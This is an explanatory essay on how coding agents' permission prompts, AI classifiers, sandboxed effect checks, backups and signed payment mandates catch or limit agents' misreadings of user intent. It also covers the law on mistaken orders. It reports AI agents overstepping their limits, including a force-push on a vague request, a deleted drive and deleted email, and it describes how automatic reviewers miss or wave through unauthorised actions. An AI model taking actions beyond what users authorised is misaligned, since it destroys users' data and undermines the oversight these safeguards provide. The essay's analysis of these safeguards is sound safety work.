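In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but rejected 39% of its plans. The company published these figures in its announcement that auto mode would become the default, so it was justifying a change to its own product. In auto mode, a second model, called the classifier, reviews actions.

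Anthropic thinks the high approval rate suggests that many people click through prompts out of habit, but most of the commands may have been harmless. If 3% of them deserved refusal, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Codex's automatic reviewer, which isn't subject to fatigue, approves about 99% of the requests it receives.

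The comparison with plans is also inconclusive. A plan contains many choices, and a user who wants to change one of them has to select "No, keep planning", so many of the rejected plans may have needed only a small change. A request to run the project's tests gives the user much less to disagree with.

Anthropic's better evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, whom an outside research company recruited:

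1. The testers did coding work in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.
2. Partway through, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm.
3. The research company recorded whether the tester approved it.
4. Anthropic compared the testers' decisions with the classifier's decisions on the same commands.

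The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers' refusal rate for dangerous commands fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

Putting the two sets of decisions together gives this table:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
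| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

The classifier stopped 937 commands and missed 116, or 11%, as Willison points out. The testers refused only 6 of those 116, so requiring both approvals would have raised the number stopped to 943.

The results are strong evidence that people often approve dangerous commands without thinking, but the exact rate may not apply to ordinary users. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had no files of their own to lose. They may also have assumed the study was set up so that they couldn't do any damage. Part of the decline over a session could be because people who approve everything quickly may get through more prompts, and so make up more of the later responses.

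Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This only weakly supports the experiment's result, because a model graded the harm and users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

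Many users avoid approval prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in the mode that bypasses nearly all of them. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had set a rule approving every command that begins with `python`. That rule allows almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send data. These users might have been right to approve every command they had seen, but the rule also approves commands they haven't seen.

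### Recognising danger and recognising intent

The commands in Anthropic's experiment were dangerous in themselves and unrelated to the tester's work, so a reviewer could refuse them without knowing what anyone had asked for. But to catch a model's misreading of a request, the reviewer has to know what the user meant.

Auto mode handles each action roughly like this:

1. If the action matches a rule in the user's settings, Claude Code usually follows the rule.
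2. It allows read-only actions and most edits in the project folder.
3. The classifier makes a quick yes-or-no decision about nearly everything else, with instructions to block an action if in doubt.
4. If it blocks the action, it considers the case again, this time reasoning before it answers.
5. If it still objects, the action doesn't run.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but normally not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. This makes it harder for the agent, or for malicious text in a file, to manipulate the classifier into approving something. But it also removes useful evidence. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked it up or made it up.

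Anthropic tested an earlier version of the classifier on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and it missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request), and the agent tried to force-push, which overwrites the history of the shared code. The request made the command look authorised, but the user might not have known that the cleanup would involve overwriting anything.

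Under Anthropic's current rules, a user who wants to unblock a force-push has to name the branch, and "you can force-push" isn't enough. This is a sensible way to confirm intent because the user has to state the detail that makes the action dangerous.

Classifiers do much worse when the user's request leaves its limits unstated. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on 128 tasks with deliberately vague limits and found that it let through 81.0% of the actions that went too far. This was partly because Claude made more than a third of its changes by editing project files, which the classifier doesn't review. But the classifier also missed 70.3% of the out-of-bounds actions it did review.

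*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the same tasks to investigate why. In one, a user asks an agent to delete old experiment files for a range of ticket numbers. The correct answer allows the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the request doesn't include this limit. The automatic reviewers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that went beyond such limits, and blocked permitted actions about as often as forbidden ones.

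Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke only rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. Recognising these actions as forbidden would have required guessing, so counting them all as the reviewers' mistakes is a little unfair. Switching to stronger models didn't help in Codex or Qwen Code. It appeared to help in Claude Code only because the stronger model refused to give a verdict on the difficult cases, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block.

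Yang and colleagues then added the missing rule to each request, for example that the agent could delete only files belonging to the user. They had the same reviewers judge the same actions again:

| Reviewer | Forbidden actions approved, rule missing | Forbidden actions approved, rule stated | Permitted actions blocked, rule missing | Permitted actions blocked, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
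| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The reviewer still made some mistakes when it recognised that the user hadn't authorised an action. In one run, Codex's reviewer gave 30 forbidden actions a low rating for authorisation and a medium rating for risk, and approved 16 of them. Its reasons for nearly all of these approvals mentioned that the action was small, limited or reversible. It had effectively accepted unauthorised actions because they wouldn't do much harm.

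Stating the rule at the start helped even more. Yang and colleagues reran all the tasks with the rules included, and none of the three agents proposed a forbidden action in 384 runs. Claude Code got the correct result in 94% of tasks, up from 25%. But these rules came from the benchmark's answers, and a real user might not think to mention that some of the files belong to a colleague. The agent could find this out by asking "Only yours, or everyone's?" before it started.

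Auto mode may make clarifying questions less common. According to its documentation, it encourages Claude to keep working without asking them, unless the user's prompt or a stored set of instructions explicitly relies on them. The classifier then has less information from the user about what they want, the information it needs most.

### When the command doesn't show what it will do

Even a careful reviewer can't always tell what a command will do. In *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to remove the files left over from building a program and then build it again. The agent proposes `make clean && make`. The Makefile, a file in the project, determines what this deletes. The approval prompt would look the same in two projects even if the command removed only the leftovers in one and the program's source code and history in the other.

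Their system, Caper, lets the reviewer judge the effects:

1. It saves a snapshot of the agent's working environment, which has no network access.
2. It runs the command there and records the files it changes, the secrets it reads and any attempts to connect to the network.
3. A model compares these effects with the user's request.
4. If the model approves, the changes stay. If not, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

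Wu and colleagues tested it on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task had a harmless twin with the same request and command. The reviewing model did much better when it could see the effects:

| What the reviewer received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
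| The same, plus the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

These tests involved hidden damage rather than misunderstandings, but a list of effects would help a user spot either. In the Antigravity case, "deletes every file on drive D:" would have been easier to judge than the command. If a request had two readings and both produced reasonable effects, the reviewing model would still have to guess which one the user meant. Caper can't take back anything that leaves the computer, so it has to block the network while it tries a command.

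### Undo, backups and narrow permissions

People can also limit the damage from a misunderstanding without trying to detect it. The expected harm from an action is roughly

*p* × (1 − *d*) × *H*

where *p* is the chance that the agent has misread the request, *d* is the chance that a reviewer stops the action if it has, and *H* is the harm that remains after any recovery. Clarifying questions lower *p*, and permission prompts raise *d*. Backups lower *H*. If reviewers stopped 13.6% of misreadings, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, prompts would reduce the expected harm by 13.6%. A backup that made up for 90% of the damage would reduce it by 90%, whether or not anyone had read the prompt.

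The developer who lost his D: drive couldn't recover the deleted files from it. Slashdot's *Google's Vibe Coding Platform Deletes Entire Drive* (2025) reports that he had already backed up most of them on another drive; a backup on D: would have been deleted too.

Narrow permissions could have prevented the damage in both the Antigravity and OpenClaw accidents. An agent that can change only the project folder can't wipe a drive. Yue wanted suggestions about her email, which an agent can make with read-only access. With that access, the agent couldn't have deleted anything even if it lost her instruction.

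| Safeguard | How it limits harm | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Permission prompt | The user can stop the action | The user approves without reading, or can't tell what the action will do |
| Undo | Restores the previous state | Nobody notices the mistake in time, or the effect has left the computer |
| Backup | Keeps a separate copy | The copy is out of date, or the agent can delete it too |
| Narrow permissions | Make some actions impossible | The mistake is within the permitted area |

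Undo works less well if the agent has to decide when to use it. Wu and colleagues tested YoloFS, a system that shows an agent what each command has changed and lets it reverse the changes. Of the 102 tasks with hidden damage, 35.3% still ended in harm, far more than with Caper. The agent undid nothing in 36 of these tasks, and the damage remained in 33 of them. On a different set of tasks, some of which involved leaked passwords, YoloFS did no better than having no safeguard, because nobody can undo sending a password.

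Making mistakes less harmful also changes when an agent should ask. In the earlier email example, a mistake was 100 times as bad as a question, so the threshold for asking was a 1% chance of a misreading. Suppose the mail program holds each message for an hour so that the user can cancel it, and a mistake is then only five times as bad as a question on average. The threshold rises to 20%. The agent could interrupt less often, and people might pay more attention to the remaining prompts, given how quickly the testers' attention fell.

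The hour, like a backup, helps only if somebody notices the mistake. If the program that deletes inactive customers each month misinterprets "inactive", a backup can restore the customers it should have kept. But the program will delete them again the next month unless somebody also corrects the rule.

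## Signed instructions and the law of mistaken orders

When an agent buys something, the shop and the bank need to know what the user authorised, but they never see the agent's permission prompts. Payment companies are therefore designing digitally signed records of users' instructions. Only the holder of a secret key can produce the signature, and it stops matching if somebody alters the signed text.

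### Buying running shoes under $100

A user might tell an agent, "Buy me some running shoes when you find a pair under $100", and go to work. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, which describes AP2, an open standard created by Google, has a very similar example. AP2 calls a signed authorisation a mandate. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how it may pay. Either one is *open* while it contains only limits and *closed* once it covers a specific purchase.

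Under the current version, set out in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the purchase would go roughly like this:

1. **Request.** The agent works out what the user wants, perhaps by asking about size and colour.
2. **Read-back.** It drafts two open mandates and repeats to the user what it expects to buy.
3. **Approval.** An approval screen shows the mandates. This screen must run on ordinary code, without a language model. The user approves with a fingerprint, for example, and the software signs the mandates. They name the agent's own key, so no other agent can use them.
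4. **Basket.** The agent finds a pair for $94, and the shop signs a record of the basket.
5. **Agent's signature.** The agent signs two closed mandates for that basket.
6. **Payment check.** The user's digital wallet checks that the payment is within the limits and releases a payment token. The card network may check this too.
7. **Shop's check.** The shop confirms that the basket hasn't changed and meets the user's limits, then starts the payment.
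8. **Processor's check.** The shop's payment processor confirms that the token belongs to this basket. The processor and the shop return signed receipts.

| | Open, approved by the user | Closed, signed by the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout mandate | One pair from a list of products, from a list of shops | The shop's signed basket: one particular pair for $94 |
| Payment mandate | At most $99.99, to one of those shops, for this checkout mandate only | $94.00 to one shop from one card |

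If the user is there when the agent has filled the basket, they can approve the closed mandates directly.

The agent has to interpret the request before anyone signs. AP2's standard limits identify products by code, so they can't express "running shoes". The agent must choose the acceptable pairs itself and list their codes. It must also interpret "under $100". The price limit includes its maximum, so the agent should enter $99.99. The limit also applies to the whole payment, so a $95 pair with $8 shipping would fail the check, even if the user was thinking only of the price of the shoes.

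AP2 defines the mandate's price limit in whole cents, but the example beside the definition has a maximum of 100.50, which looks like dollars. If one company wrote 10000 to mean $100 and another read it as $10,000, the limit would be a hundred times too high.

The documentation's sample purchase, a $199 sneaker, has a different weakness. In the open mandate, the size appears only in the product's code, `supershoe_limited_edition_gold_sneaker_womens_9_0`. If the approval screen showed only product titles, someone who wears a size 8 could approve a size 9 without knowing it. The title in the shop's basket, which comes later, does include "Women's 9", but the user may have left by then.

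### What the signatures prove

Suppose the user runs on muddy trails, and the agent lists three pairs of road shoes by model names the user doesn't recognise. The user approves the list, and the agent buys a pair. The signatures are all valid, and together they are strong evidence that somebody approved these limits on the user's behalf, that this agent chose the basket, and that the shop offered it for $94. But they don't show that the user wanted road shoes, so in engineering terms the purchase has passed verification but not validation.

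AP2's documentation presents its principle of "Verifiable Intent, Not Inferred Action" as the answer to agents that make incorrect purchases. But the agent still infers the user's intent when it drafts the mandate, and the specification doesn't cover how it should do this. Elsewhere, the documentation claims only that the limits bound the damage even if the model chooses badly. This is easier to defend, since the wrong shoes can't cost more than $99.99. Signed limits are well suited to prompt injection, in which text planted by an attacker takes control of a model. AP2's designers assume that nobody can prevent it, so they treat every agent as a possible attacker.

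The user may not hold the key that signs their mandate. UCP's *AP2 Mandates Extension*, which connects AP2 to a wider shopping standard, gives two options. The user's wallet can sign with a key tied to a credential from their bank, or the company that runs the shopping platform can sign with its own key after the user consents. With the platform's key, the shop has to trust that the signature implies consent. If the agent misread the user, the main evidence of the user's approval would then come from the company whose agent made the mistake.

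The standard mandate also has no field for the user's original words. AP2 is designed to keep conversations with the agent private, which is reasonable, but the request for trail shoes may then exist only in the platform's chat log. In a dispute, the card network can compare the purchase with the mandate, and the two will match even if the mandate misstates the request.

### Mastercard's version

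Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), a draft specification, works in much the same way. It links three layers of signed records:

| Layer | Who signs it | What it contains | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The provider of the user's card credential | The user's identity, card details and device key | About a year |
| 2 | The user's device | The user's limits and the agent's key | 24 hours to 30 days |
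| 3 | The agent | The final basket for the shop and the final payment for the network | About five minutes |

A user who is present signs the final purchase in layer 2, which then lasts about 15 minutes, and there is no third layer.

Layer 2 always carries a signature from the user's device, which is better evidence of the user's involvement than a platform's signature, but the user can still approve a mistaken list. Software checks the amount, payee and merchant, while the product name, brand, colour and size are only informational, so a note that the shoes should be for trails wouldn't stop the purchase of road shoes. Mastercard's draft leaves dispute resolution out of scope, and AP2 also omits the details of how it would work.

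The two designs may converge, because the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry body that sets standards for signing in without passwords, is using both as starting points for common specifications. In September, EMVCo (2026), the technical body for card payments, proposed a shared record of what a consumer has authorised, for cases such as recurring purchases and cumulative budgets. If a user allows an agent $100 a month for running gear, a shop can't tell whether a pair of shoes fits the budget without knowing what the agent has spent elsewhere. A shared record would provide that information, but if the agent had misread the user's limit, every shop would apply the same wrong limit.

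### The right to correct an order

Lawmakers dealt with mistaken online orders long before shopping agents existed. Section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, covers errors a person makes while dealing with someone else's "electronic agent". The term includes any program that acts without a person reviewing each step, such as an ordinary online checkout. Article 11 of the EU's 2000 E-Commerce Directive requires online sellers to let customers correct input errors before they order.

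| | UETA, section 10 | E-Commerce Directive, Article 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the protection | An individual dealing with another party's electronic agent | Anyone ordering by technological means, though businesses can agree otherwise |
| What the seller must provide | An opportunity to prevent or correct the error | Appropriate, effective and accessible means to identify and correct input errors before ordering |
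| What the customer must do | Notify the seller promptly on learning of the error, take reasonable steps to return the goods, and not have used or benefited from them | Nothing specified |
| If the seller provides no such opportunity | The customer can cancel the order's effect | National law decides |

Suppose someone types 11 instead of 1 and orders eleven pairs of shoes. If the site takes the order without giving the customer a chance to review it, section 10 lets the customer cancel by meeting the conditions in the table, and the seller can't remove this right by contract. If the site showed "11 pairs, $1,034" and the customer clicked "Confirm", this right doesn't apply, and the customer would have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which is usually harder.

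Article 11 also requires the seller to acknowledge the order without undue delay. Its rule on correcting errors doesn't apply to contracts made entirely by email or similar individual messages.

### When the user's own agent makes the mistake

Neither rule fits the road shoes well. Section 10 protects an individual who makes an error with *another* party's electronic agent. Here the user's own agent made the error, and the user never dealt with the shop. Even a user who mistyped their size would have made the error with their own agent. The result might be different if the shop had supplied the assistant, since the user would then be dealing with the shop's electronic agent. The user would still have to argue that the assistant's misreading counts as the *user's* error, perhaps because the request was vague.

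Under Article 11, the shop could offer a page for reviewing the order, but only the agent would see it. The page would list road shoes, which is what the agent meant to order, so the agent would see no mistake. People can catch typing errors on a review page because they know what they meant to type. The user would have to see the page to catch the agent's misreading, and the law's reference to "input errors" doesn't clearly require that.

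The user does see AP2's approval screen, so a shop might argue that the user has already had a chance to correct the order. That argument is fair if the screen showed "road running shoes, women's size 9", but much weaker if it showed only three unfamiliar model names. The user also approves the open mandates before the shop creates a basket, so the screen can't show everything the agent will later decide.

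If these rules don't help, the user has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake. In the US, when only one party was mistaken, that party can generally escape the contract only if they didn't bear the risk of the mistake and either enforcement would be unconscionable or the other side caused the mistake or had reason to know of it. A shop has no reason to suspect a mistake when an agent orders one pair of road shoes for $94, but it might if the agent ordered 94 pairs for a private address.

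Courts have applied similar reasoning to trading software. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court held that a cryptocurrency exchange broke its contract by cancelling trades in which software had paid about 250 times the market price. Because the programs had worked as designed, the court asked what the seller's programmer had known, and found that he hadn't known the buyers would be acting under a mistake. This approach would be awkward to apply to a language model, since no programmer decides in advance which shoes it will choose.

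### Who pays for the wrong shoes

One view is that the user should bear the loss. UETA's official commentary treats an electronic agent as a tool, and people are generally responsible for the results of the tools they use. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. Holding the user responsible protects the shop, which can't know what the user told the agent. But the commentary also covers the possibility that programs will learn and act autonomously, and leaves courts free to take those abilities into account.

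Another view puts more responsibility on the company that provides the agent. According to *Protocol Deep Dive*, the first version of AP2, from 2025, generally held the user, merchant or card issuer liable, and held an AI agent liable only if it got a "load-bearing decision" wrong. It also distinguished wrong choices the user had approved from those the user hadn't. The provider can improve the agent and spread the cost of errors over many customers, which a single user can't do. But the provider could reply that the request was vague and that the user approved the list.

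The shop might bear the loss if it had reason to suspect a mistake. In 2024 the UN's commission on trade law adopted a model law on automated contracts that includes an optional rule like this. Under the rule, a party can't rely on an action by the other party's automated system if it knew, or should have known, that the other party couldn't reasonably have expected that action. The rule would help with the 94 pairs but probably not with the one pair of road shoes. It has legal force only in countries that enact it.

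The courts may take some time to settle who pays for an agent's mistaken purchase. Amazon's November 2025 lawsuit against Perplexity over its shopping agent is about the agent's access to Amazon's site, not who pays for mistakes. A signed mandate could make the user's position worse, because US law limits a cardholder's liability to $50 only for *unauthorised* credit card charges, and a valid mandate is evidence that the user authorised the charge.

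A fair division of the loss would depend on what the user saw. If the approval screen clearly showed the detail that turned out to be wrong, the user should arguably bear the loss. If the user had asked for trail shoes and the screen didn't show that the selected pair were road shoes, the provider should pay. With the user's consent, the mandate could include their original request next to the agent's interpretation, so that anyone resolving a dispute could compare the two.

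A user who receives the wrong shoes may not need to argue about the mistake, because they can usually return them. The shop in AP2's sample purchase accepts returns for 30 days, and EU consumers can return most goods they buy online within 14 days without giving a reason. Returns wouldn't work in another example from AP2's documentation, in which a user asks for two concert tickets "close to the main stage" for no more than $1,000. The EU's right of withdrawal doesn't cover tickets for an event on a specific date, and none of AP2's standard limits can specify how close the seats must be. The shop can require the user to come back and confirm the purchase, and it should do so for these tickets, showing the actual seats on a plan of the venue.
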